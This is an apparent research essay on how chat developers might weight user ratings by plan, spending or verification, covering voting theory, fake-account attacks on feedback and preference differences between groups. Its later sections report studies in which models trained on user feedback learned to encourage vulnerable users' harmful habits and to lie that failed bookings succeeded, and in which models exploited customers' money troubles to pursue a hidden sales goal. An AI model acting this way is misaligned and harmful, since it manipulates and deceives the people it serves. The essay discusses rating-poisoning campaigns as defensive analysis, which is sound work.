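Using the feedback only for evaluation keeps planted ratings out of training. The developer could show two versions of the model to randomly chosen logged-out visitors and compare the reactions. An attacker who gives every answer a thumbs-up would raise both scores and obscure the difference, but would have to tell the versions apart to favour one. That may be possible, since Huang and colleagues could identify with over 95% accuracy which of 22 models had written an answer, largely by counting words. Two versions of the same model should be harder to distinguish.

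The developer can still include visitors who don't click in such a comparison by looking for complaints in their next message. *WildFeedback* used this approach on WildChat's conversations. Its automatic classifier found 74% of the cases where human readers saw a satisfied user, but only 48% of those where they saw a dissatisfied one. It would therefore undercount complaints, though a comparison would still be fair if the classifier missed the same share for both versions.

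Evaluation can also influence the model. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because the users who tried it liked it, so an attacker who can sway a test may affect what everyone gets. The developer should therefore use logged-out users' reactions as a reason to investigate a version, and base the decision to release it on other evidence as well. With that precaution, evaluation is the best of the four options for a developer with no anonymous token system, because it shows whether the model is failing people who don't have accounts and doesn't require them to identify themselves.

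Anonymous tokens would let logged-out users influence training directly. Privacy Pass, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, already lets browsers show websites such tokens so that users don't have to solve a CAPTCHA. Apple's devices have supported these tokens since 2022. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and another company issues the token without learning which site the user is visiting. A chat developer could accept one or two tokens per device each month.

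Such a limit applies per device, so someone with a phone and a laptop could rate twice as often as someone with only a phone. If an attacker needs 250 to 1,000 ratings and each device allows two a month, a one-month campaign takes 125 to 500 devices. At an assumed $50 per used phone, that would cost $6,250 to $25,000. The attacker could reuse the phones the next month, which makes a long campaign cheaper than one that relies on subscriptions. People with old phones or shared computers might not be able to get tokens. A personhood credential would solve the multiple-device problem, but only for people who are able and willing to enrol.

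## Whether paying, verified and heavy users want different things from a model

Giving some users' feedback extra weight does little harm if everyone wants the same answers, because the weighting changes the result only when the groups' preferences differ. If 60% of subscribers and 60% of free users prefer answer A to answer B, A gets 60% of the total weight no matter how much each subscriber's choice counts.

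Paying, verified and heavy users can differ from other users in three ways. They may ask about different things, in which case giving their feedback extra weight teaches the model more about, say, spreadsheets and less about homework. They may be quicker or slower to rate an answer. Or they may prefer a different answer to the same question. This last difference matters most, because no single answer then suits both groups. It is also the hardest to measure, because a developer can count topics from its logs but has to show both groups the same answers to compare their preferences.

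### What people ask

A chart in OpenAI's Signals data compares how likely messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans are to be about work, starting in September 2024. OpenAI presents it as a guide to what people use ChatGPT for, so it measures use rather than preference. Even if Pro subscribers send more work messages than free users, both groups may want the same kind of email or formula.

The published data also covers country, age and typically masculine or feminine first names, but not whether OpenAI has verified the user. OpenAI (2026) excludes people who opted out of training, so it misses some of the users who care most about privacy.

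Jobs give a rough idea of what subscribers might ask about, since people in well-paid work can more easily afford a plan. Chatterji and colleagues used public information about the occupations of roughly 40,000 people on free or paid individual ChatGPT plans. The table shows how many of their messages were about work, and how many of those work messages asked for technical help, such as programming or calculations.

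| Occupation | Messages about work | Technical help, as a share of work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 57% | 37% |
| Management and business | 50% | about 8% |
| Engineering and science | 48% | 16% |
| Other professions, such as law and health care | 44% | about 8% |
| Non-professional jobs | 40% | about 8% |

Education made a similar difference. Work accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with some graduate education. These gaps shrank by about half when the researchers adjusted for occupation, age and other characteristics. People with public career details may also differ from other users.

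If subscribers include many programmers, giving their feedback extra weight would make feedback on code count for more. But people in different jobs often want similar help. In every occupation group for which the researchers could report at least two work activities, making decisions and solving problems was one of the two most common.

What people ask for also varies by country. OpenAI reports that 7.8% of messages worldwide involve making, analysing or finding images and other media, compared with more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. A weight that reduced Latin American users' influence would therefore also reduce the influence of feedback on images.

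*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) provides the closest evidence on wealth. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, almost all native English speakers in Britain or the United States, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, and the researchers counted the bottom three rungs as lower class and the top three as upper class. Upper-class participants used chatbots more often, and more for work, learning and technical tasks. Lower-class participants used them more for entertainment, brainstorming and general-knowledge questions.

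The participants also shared 6,482 messages they had sent to chatbots. Lower-class participants' messages averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for upper-class participants, whose messages were slightly more abstract.

Bassignana and colleagues call the links between class and chatbot use strong, but their statistical tests show only that the links are unlikely to be due to chance. Their figures can be used to calculate Cramér's V, which measures the strength of a link from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). It is about 0.18 for how often people use chatbots and 0.10 for the tasks they use them for. Knowing someone's class would therefore help very little in guessing what they ask, and most of the variation is among people of the same class. The survey covered only use, so it doesn't show whether people of different classes would choose different answers.

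Heavy users don't seem to ask for very different things either, though the evidence is thin. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's earliest users, who are heavier users, sent a similar share of messages unrelated to work as users overall. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people have tried twice as many kinds of task as they had in their first four weeks. But this is a running total, so some increase was inevitable.

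A difference in topics is less serious than a difference in taste because a model can learn to answer coding questions one way and recipe questions another. Giving programmers' ratings extra weight needn't change the answers cooks get. But a habit learned in one kind of conversation can spread to others, as with the needless goodbyes of Meta's model. If programmers reward terse answers, people asking about grief might get terse answers too.

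### How readily people rate

Users who rate answers often gain extra influence over the model, and those who rate mainly when something goes wrong teach it mostly about its failures. To find out whether subscribers do either, a developer would have to compare the number of ratings per answer on each plan and the share of those ratings that are positive.

Comparing feedback from paying, verified and heavy users with feedback from other users can mislead if the groups ask about different things. Chatterji and colleagues roughly estimated from follow-up messages that conversations about feelings, relationships and other self-expression had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

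Suppose subscribers and free users are both satisfied with 73% of technical answers and 88% of personal ones, as those ratios imply. If half of subscribers' ratings concern technical help and half concern personal matters, 80% will be positive. If only a tenth of free users' ratings concern technical help and the rest personal matters, 86% will be positive. Subscribers would look harder to please only because more of their ratings concern technical help. The developer has to compare ratings within each topic to avoid this mistake.

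Inferring satisfaction from people's messages may introduce another bias. Bassignana and colleagues found that people of lower socioeconomic status more often wrote "hello" and "thank you" to chatbots. A classifier that treats thanks as a sign of satisfaction could overestimate how well the model serves them, a problem that thumbs-up buttons avoid.

### Which answer people prefer to the same question

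People disagree within groups as well as between them. Suppose a service has equal numbers of subscribers and free users, and 60% of subscribers but only 50% of free users prefer the shorter of two answers. Overall, 55% prefer it, and each group is 5 percentage points away from that figure. The share of the variation that lies between the groups is

$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{0.05^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 1\%$$

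The other 99% of the variation is disagreement among subscribers and among free users, so knowing someone's plan would barely help predict which answer they prefer. But a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups is large enough for account weighting to decide a close contest. Weighting can therefore do harm even when people within each group disagree widely, depending on how far apart the groups' averages are.

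*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models that are now old. Participants wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community, so two-thirds were meant to bring out values or disagreement.

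Where people lived affected which models they preferred. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. Preferences also depended on the subject of the conversation. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Two groups with the same tastes could therefore favour different models just because they talk about different things.

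Kirk and colleagues looked for cases where different people had asked nearly the same question, so that they could separate differences in preference from differences in topic. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers, but this doesn't show how much of the disagreement was related to religion, nationality or membership of any other group.

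The researchers also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from part of the US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. When only men chose, the US sample as a whole fared worse than when a representative group chose. When only white participants chose, the sample's average was better, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction after introducing an account weight could miss the same kind of harm.

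Even the most popular model in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. Most people would therefore still have preferred a different model if each group had been given its proper share of influence.

Participants agreed more about practical qualities. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. This suggests that weighting feedback by account would do less harm on practical questions than on moral ones. But people's later ratings of answers were only weakly related to the qualities they had called important, so people who agree on which qualities matter may still disagree about actual answers.

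### Everyday questions with different values

Everyday questions can also divide people if the answers reflect different values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose one of four answers. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposing values, such as traditional and secular values, or security and personal freedom. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

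In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the balanced answers. But every combination of values, such as tradition with security or secular values with personal freedom, also had many clear supporters in each country. A user's country is therefore a poor guide to their values. This doesn't settle how far the countries' averages differ, which a developer would need to know to predict the effect of a weight. The survey probably also overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose answers that differed in values, while two ordinary drafts of a travel plan may differ only in length.

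The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, and almost all of the ordinary English answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. These positions matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Ratings can hide differences between groups when the answers being rated are too similar. Suppose free users are more religious than subscribers, and both see two secular replies to a question about bereavement. Both groups may pick the warmer reply, and the developer would conclude that they want the same thing. Changing how much each account counts can't fix this, because nobody had a chance to choose a religious reply. The developer first has to offer more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised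 the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

Language can cause a similar problem. Models' answers leaned less towards secular values and personal freedom in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models' answers leaned away from them in Hindi. If Indian subscribers write more in English than Indian free users do, the two groups will be rating different kinds of answer. The developer would then have to compare the two groups' ratings within each language.

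The same team published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 opening requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree and how much of that disagreement is related to country, age or gender. The participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, so they may judge more carefully than customers who click a thumbs-up in passing.

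### How much individual users differ

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individuals instead of groups. It used Chatbot Arena votes from 115 of 13,383 people, selecting those who had voted at least 25 times. It ranked the models separately for each person, then measured how closely each ranking correlated with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

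The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts both models' scores after every vote. The overall ranking is almost useless to the typical heavy user if the first figure is right, but a moderately good guide if the second is.

Chance could explain much of the difference between individuals. A person with 25 votes sees each of the site's 20 models only two or three times on average. A model that wins both of its comparisons can top that person's Bradley-Terry ranking, while a single vote can change an Elo score by only a limited amount. Gârbacea and colleagues argue instead that Elo smooths away real differences between people. One way to test this is to split each person's votes in half and rank the models separately from each half. If a person's two rankings barely match, most of their apparent disagreement with other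 people is probably noise.

Some of the disagreement seems to depend on what people ask and how they write. The researchers trained a program on these features for 97 users and tested how well it predicted the model scores of the other 18. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than a guess based on the average user. But they also used those 18 users to choose the program's settings, so the gain would probably be smaller for new users.

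Everyone in this study was a heavy user by Chatbot Arena's standards, but they had no obvious preferences in common. Giving heavy users' feedback more weight might therefore amplify many conflicting opinions instead of pushing the model in one direction. The study excluded everyone with fewer than 25 votes, so it can't show whether heavy users as a group differ from occasional ones.

A developer could compare subscribers and free users more directly by showing the same pairs of answers to randomly chosen people on each plan and asking them to pick one from each pair. If the two groups' choices differ by only a percentage point or two on most topics, weighting feedback by account type will do little harm on those topics. The gap is likely to be larger on religion, politics and family life than on spreadsheets.

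### Whether experienced users are better judges

Some differences between groups may justify giving one group's feedback more weight. A programmer is more likely than a beginner to notice insecure code, and someone who uses a model every day may have learned where it tends to make mistakes. If subscribers or heavy users judge difficult answers more accurately, giving their ratings more weight could improve the model for everyone.

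Ordinary readers have trouble judging some answers. When Chatterji and colleagues had people label conversations to check their classifiers, they left out the chatbot's replies, partly because judging a reply can require expertise in the subject. Some of OpenAI's expert testers also sensed a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which ordinary users liked. But the testers' job was to examine the model, so this doesn't show that a subscriber would have noticed more than a free user.

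A standard result from the theory of voting shows how much extra weight better judgment would justify. Suppose one of two answers is really better, and people make their mistakes independently of each other. If a person picks the better answer with probability $p$, the most accurate group decision gives that person a weight proportional to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table assumes that free users pick the better answer 60% of the time.

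| How often subscribers are right | Best weight for a subscriber, if a free user has 1 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 65% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 88% | about 5 |

Only a very large difference in skill would therefore justify a fivefold weight. The right weight is lower if subscribers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because many of them are programmers who trust confident-sounding code. The formula doesn't apply to matters of taste, where neither answer is correct.

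Payment and heavy use are also crude signs of expertise, because people are experts only in certain subjects. A programmer with a Pro plan may judge code well but be worse at judging medical advice than a nurse on the free plan. Someone who uses a chatbot all day may know how it tends to respond without knowing whether its answer about tax law is right. They could also become less careful as they come to trust it.

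The PRISM and Chatbot Arena studies can't show whether heavy or paying users are better judges, because they recorded which answers people preferred but not whether those answers were correct. A developer could test this by asking users to choose between pairs of answers it can check, such as solutions to maths problems or code it can run. With 10,000 independent judgments from each group, it could measure the difference in accuracy to within about 1.3 percentage points. The result would hold only for the subjects tested, so a gap on maths problems wouldn't justify giving one group's feedback extra weight on relationship advice.

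Weighting users by their record of good judgment would be fairer than weighting them by plan. But the average ChatGPT user rates about one answer every nine months, so collecting ten ratings from them would take more than seven years. An attacker could build a good record much faster by having another model solve the maths problems, then use the extra weight to promote a false claim. The developer could avoid both problems by hiring experts to judge difficult technical answers and relying on users' ratings only for clarity, tone and usefulness, on which subscribers have no special authority.

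## Choosing a weight between resistance to fakes and fair representation

If subscribers judge answers better than other users do, that would justify giving their feedback only modest extra weight. The obvious reason for a larger weight is protection against fake accounts. The amount of protection depends on which answers honest users prefer, and in some cases weighting makes an attack easier.

### How much influence a weight gives

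Suppose people choose between two answers, A and B. Let $W_A$ be the total weight of the accounts that chose A, and $W_B$ the total for B. With the Bradley-Terry formula, weighted training looks for the score gap $r = r_A - r_B$ that minimises

$$L(r) = W_A \log(1+e^{-r}) + W_B \log(1+e^{r})$$

The minimum is at $r = \ln(W_A/W_B)$, so only the ratio of the two totals matters. Doubling every account's weight changes nothing.

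If payers make up a share $p$ of the raters, each person rates once, and a payer's choice has weight $w$ while everyone else's has weight 1, the payers' influence share is

$$I = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

Subscribers are about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If they were also 8% of the raters, a weight of 5 would give them 30% of the influence, and a weight of 12 would give them about half. Without a cap on ratings per account, $p$ has to be the payers' share of ratings, not their share of raters.

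### How a weight can reverse a result

In an invented example, 1,000 honest people compare the same two answers. Of these, 920 use the free plan and 80 pay. Among the free users, 55% prefer answer A, but only 35% of the paying users do.

With equal weights, A gets 506 votes from free users and 28 from payers, or 53.4% of the total. With a weight of 5, the payers' 28 votes count as 140, and A gets 646 out of 1,320, or 48.9%. Free users favour A by 92 votes and payers favour B by 24, so A and B tie when $24w = 92$, a weight of about 3.8, and B wins at any higher weight.

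The score gap $r$ moves only from 0.14 to −0.04, but this can change the model's behaviour a lot. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The tuned model would then give A 80% of the time with equal weights and 40% of the time with a weight of 5. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, so the actual change would probably be smaller.

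The change in A's share of the vote follows a simple rule. If $a_{\text{pay}}$ and $a_{\text{free}}$ are the shares of each group that prefer A, then

$$\text{change} = (I - p)\,(a_{\text{pay}} - a_{\text{free}})$$

Here the weight raises the payers' influence by 22 percentage points and the groups differ by 20 points, so A loses about 4.5 points. If the groups differed by only 2 points, A would lose less than half a point.

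### Adding fake accounts

Suppose an attacker opens free accounts that all choose B. With equal weights, 68 fakes produce a tie and one more makes B win, so the attacker needs fakes equal to about 6.8% of the honest users. With a weight of 2, the attacker needs only 4.4%. Each fake account now has a smaller share of the total weight, but A's lead has shrunk even more because the payers who prefer B count twice.

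If 75% of payers prefer A instead, the number of fakes needed rises from 13.2% of honest users with equal weights to 29.2% with a weight of 5. The table shows both cases.

| Weight for payers | Payers' influence share | Fakes needed for a tie, if 35% of payers prefer A | Fakes needed for a tie, if 75% of payers prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 68 | 132 |
| 2 | 15% | 44 | 172 |
| 5 | 30% | None, because B already wins | 292 |
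| 12 | 51% | None, because B already wins | 572 |

The number of fakes needed is the free users' lead for A plus $w$ times the payers' lead for A. A weight therefore improves resistance only if the payers prefer A to the answer the attacker wants. A developer can't count on this, because attackers choose the subject. Someone promoting expensive accounting software may find that subscribers, unlike free users, already prefer it, and the weight would then reduce the number of fakes needed.

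An attacker can also buy paid accounts. Suppose a free account costs $1 to open and a paid one costs $20. In the case where 75% of payers prefer A, the cheapest attack costs $132 with equal weights, $292 with a weight of 5 and $892 with a weight of 20. Above 20, paid accounts give more weight per dollar, so the attacker switches to them and the cost falls back towards $800. The best weight for security alone in this case is therefore 20, the ratio of the two prices. But that weight would give paying users, who are 8% of the honest raters, 63% of the influence.

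### Voting rules that false names can't exploit

Researchers who study voting call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting more than once. Ordinary majority voting is not false-name-proof, even though it gives people no reason to lie about which of two options they prefer.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which voting rules remain possible when people can easily cast extra votes. He considered rules that treat all options alike and never leave anyone worse off for voting. With two options, the most responsive rule of this kind chooses an option if every vote favours it, and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, each option has a 50% chance of winning. No developer would train a model this way, but the result explains why a feedback system needs some cost or check per account, which a better way of counting votes can't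 replace.

Even a small cost helps a great deal. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each person's first vote is free and each further vote costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. If both options have at least one vote and A has $x_A$ votes to B's $x_B$, with A ahead or level, the best rule chooses A with probability

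$$P_A = \min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most $c$, so it is never worth more than it costs. If $c$ is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than $1/(2c)$. Such close results become rare as the number of voters grows, so the rule almost always picks the option that most people prefer.

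The rule's protection depends on how much winning is worth to an attacker. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example vote under this rule with equal weights, and A leads by 68. If an extra account costs $20 and winning is worth $2,000 to an attacker, $c$ is 0.01, and a lead of 50 is enough to guarantee a win. If winning is worth $200,000, $c$ is 0.0001, and the rule can give A only a 50.7% chance of winning.

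Wagman and Conitzer note that costs can differ between people, as long as the designer knows a minimum that applies to everyone. For a chat model, this minimum is the cost of the cheapest way to get one more account, which may be using a free promotion or renting a credential rather than paying the advertised price.

The protection mostly disappears if several people who want the same result share the cost. Suppose A and B have two votes each and $c$ is 0.15. If both of A's supporters add a vote, A's chance rises to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. To prevent this, each vote has to affect the result much less as the number of voters grows. When $c$ is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of people prefer A, the best rule of this kind picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time, however many people vote. In the example, it would give A only a 51.4% chance,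 while the rule for lone attackers would make A certain to win.

A charge per account therefore protects better against a lone business than against a political movement or a fan club whose members all want the same result and would each pay a little. A developer needs other signs to catch a group like that, such as many accounts rating the same subject within a few days.

Conitzer also proposed checking some voters instead of charging all of them. In *Limited verification of identities to induce false-name-proofness* (Conitzer, 2007), the system looks at what people reported and then checks selected groups of reports. A chat developer could similarly ask for proof of identity only when a cluster of ratings would change the model's answer on some subject. Most users would then never have to show a document, though people with unusual opinions might have to do so more often.

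### What happens with more than two answers

When a chat model can answer a question in many ways, pooling people's choices between pairs of answers has side effects that don't appear in an example with only two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on many people's choices ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

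Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but B has the highest average, so training favours B. If the model had never produced C, training would have favoured A. A developer who tests a weight on pairs of answers could therefore get a different result once people rate a wider range. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chat model and the answers it offers change as developers collect feedback.

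Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Fake accounts could do the same without voting for A, so a developer who looked only for suspicious praise of A would miss them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training methods under which raters gain little or nothing by misreporting. It assumes that the raters are representative of the population whose preferences the model should follow. A pool that gives payers extra weight doesn't meet that condition unless payers want the same things as everyone else.

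Pairwise choices also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly pleases the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

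Suppose 20% of the students using the service have low incomes and all of them want the information, while everyone else votes against it. Each low-income student's vote would have to count more than four times as much as another student's for the information to win. Giving paying users more weight would probably reduce low-income students' influence, because students with more money are more likely to pay. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the answer with the highest average benefit from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. The choices don't show how much each person cares about an answer, and weighting payers more doesn't add that information, because a payment shows roughly what the whole service is worth to someone.

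Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the average benefit that users get from a tuned model can fall below the best average that any model could have given them. The worst-case ratio depends on a number $\beta$ (not the penalty strength above) that measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. For large $\beta$, every method that uses only one choice per person can fall short by a factor of about $\beta/2$. Standard preference tuning can fall short by a factor of at least about $\beta$. When the tuned model also has to stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require, the factor can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

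An alternative called Nash learning reaches the lower limit of about $\beta/2$. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. A developer could therefore reduce the worst-case loss by changing the training method, without giving anyone extra weight. But the paper doesn't claim that ordinary feedback comes close to these worst cases. The guarantees apply to the population that the votes represent, so if a developer gives payers a weight of 5, Nash learning protects the average benefit of an imaginary population in which 30% of people pay.

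### Subjects with few honest ratings

The 1,000 raters in the example all judged the same question. An obscure subject may have only a handful of raters, or none. Hillel and colleagues suggested that this scarcity is why a few hundred planted ratings among a much larger pool could shift their model's answers.

In the formula for the ideal tuned model, the effect of a fake vote depends heavily on the number of honest raters. Suppose 1,000 honest people are evenly split between A and B, and the penalty strength is again 0.1. One fake vote for B lowers the share of answers that say A by about half a percentage point. If a fake account costs $20, the attack pays only if a complete switch from A to B is worth more than about $4,000 to the attacker. With 10 honest people, one fake vote lowers the share from 50% to 14%, and the attack pays if a complete switch is worth more than about $55. Real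 training spreads the effect of each rating over many questions, so these figures are only a guide to how sharply the risk rises as honest ratings become scarce.

Giving payers' votes more weight doesn't help much here. If 8% of raters pay, 10 honest raters will typically include at most one payer, and multiplying that person's vote by 5 adds only 4 votes against perhaps 250 fakes. The payer may also agree with the attacker.

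How the developer applies the weight may matter too. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples in training data matters more than their share of it. If this is also true of feedback, lowering free accounts' weight to 0.2 is probably safer than raising payers' weight to 5. Both give the same ratio, but raising payers' weight leaves each planted rating from a free account at full strength, while lowering free accounts' weight makes it push the model a fifth as hard. In theory both have the same ideal solution, but training stops before reaching it, so the difference can matter. Some training programs rescale each step automatically, which would cancel part of the difference.

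### Models that learn to please particular groups

Using influence shares also means assuming that the model gives everyone the same answer. But a model can often tell users apart by their language, the topics they ask about or what they say about themselves, and can learn to answer them differently.

If the reward model can recognise payers perfectly, the weight does not affect the ideal solution. The score gap is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, for free users and $\ln(0.35/0.65)$, or −0.62, for payers, so free users mostly get A and payers mostly get B. This may suit everyone on a matter of taste, such as the length of an answer, but it is dangerous if some people give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them.

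*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this danger with simulated users. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 acted as a therapist for people with problems such as addiction. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to continue the harmful habit. Background notes described this group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent.

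After several rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model encouraged the vulnerable users' habits but still gave other users appropriate advice. The effect appeared even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also appeared when the notes didn't say that these users were gullible, so the model could learn from other differences between the groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change when 2% of users were vulnerable, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages.

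A group's feedback can therefore have a substantial effect even when its influence share is low. If the vulnerable 2% were all free users, giving paying users a weight of 5 would cut the group's share to 1.5%, but the model would probably still learn to flatter them. If some of them were subscribers, the weight would strengthen that tendency.

Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy experiment, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In a separate experiment on booking travel, this filtering stopped the model from lying that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model tried to talk people out of booking instead.

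The experiments used simulated users and models that are small and old by current standards. A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), built on the same scenarios and found that safety training can reduce or worsen this kind of harm, depending on the scenario's design. Two of the original scenarios contained only users who rewarded harmful answers, so the study had to add users who didn't. The therapy experiment is therefore better evidence of targeting than the other experiments.

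More recent models can use personal details against people when a company tells them to promote something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a customer-service assistant with a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

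Of the 15 models, 14 followed the hidden goal, and 12 of those used a customer's distress or money trouble to promote it. Across the nine open models, such replies were 10 percentage points more common when the customer said money was tight than when they said it was no issue, after adjusting for the models' behaviour without a goal. Only GPT-6.1-sol largely ignored the goal, promoting it in at most 2.1% of replies. The behaviour came from an instruction, not from training on feedback, so the study doesn't show that ratings would produce it. It does show that one sentence about money is enough to make many models treat a customer differently, and money is one of the things most likely to separate subscribers from free users.

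A developer could look for such differences with the method in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which involves asking a model the same question with no description of the user, with a description of the actual user, and with a description of someone as different as possible. By using descriptions of a typical subscriber and a typical free user, the developer would see whether the model more often tells one group what they want to hear.

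### A gate, a step or a weight that rises with spending

A developer can give paying users more influence in three main ways: counting only their ratings (a gate), giving every payer the same extra weight (a step), or giving payers more weight the more they spend (a rising weight).

To compare them, suppose that 72 of the 80 payers in the example spend $20 a month and the other eight spend $200. The step gives each payer a weight of 5. The rising weight starts at 1 and adds 1 for every $5 spent, so the $20 payers get a weight of 5 and the $200 payers get a weight of 41.

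| Scheme | Influence share of all 80 payers | Influence share of the eight biggest spenders | Cheapest route for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8% | 0.8% | Free accounts |
| Gate | 100% | 10% | Paid accounts |
| Step | 30% | 3% | Free or paid accounts, whichever gives more weight per dollar |
| Rising weight | 43% | 20% | Free accounts, or spending more on a few paid ones |

The gate makes free fake accounts useless, however many there are. It also excludes 920 honest people who don't pay, and if most payers prefer B, B wins without any attack. Payers are a much smaller group, so fewer paid fakes can outvote them. If 75% of the 80 payers prefer A, 40 paid fakes produce a tie. Under the step, an attacker would need 59 paid fakes.

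A rising weight is the worst of the three for a general chat model. Eight people, less than 1% of the raters, get a fifth of the influence. An attacker also no longer needs many accounts, because one account that spends enough can have the weight of a hundred. A single account is harder to detect, since developers usually find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave alike.

Making the weight rise more slowly than spending would limit the biggest spenders' influence, but it would reward people for splitting their money between accounts. If the weight followed the square root of spending, a person who put $200 into one account would have about three times the weight of a $20 account, while a person who split the same $200 between ten accounts would have ten times the weight. The developer could prevent this by limiting each person to one account, but that would require the identity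 checks that a payment rule was meant to avoid.

A weight that rises with spending gives even less protection against fakes if attackers can get their money back. Ramji and colleagues show that if a market ranks sellers by the amount spent, a seller can raise its own rank with one fake customer, who makes a small payment to another seller and a huge one to the cheating seller. This costs about two transaction fees, however high the seller wants to rank. Refunds, resold credits and a chat developer's payments to people who build tools on its platform might allow something similar.

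Some systems base the weight on a participant's record instead. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) does this for federated learning, in which many computers train a model together without sharing their data. Under a simulated Sybil attack, weighting votes by each computer's past contributions worked better than counting votes equally, basing votes on a deposit, or requiring each newcomer to solve a computing puzzle. But the simulation could check every verdict against a correct answer, which most chat ratings lack, and most users leave too few ratings to build up a record.

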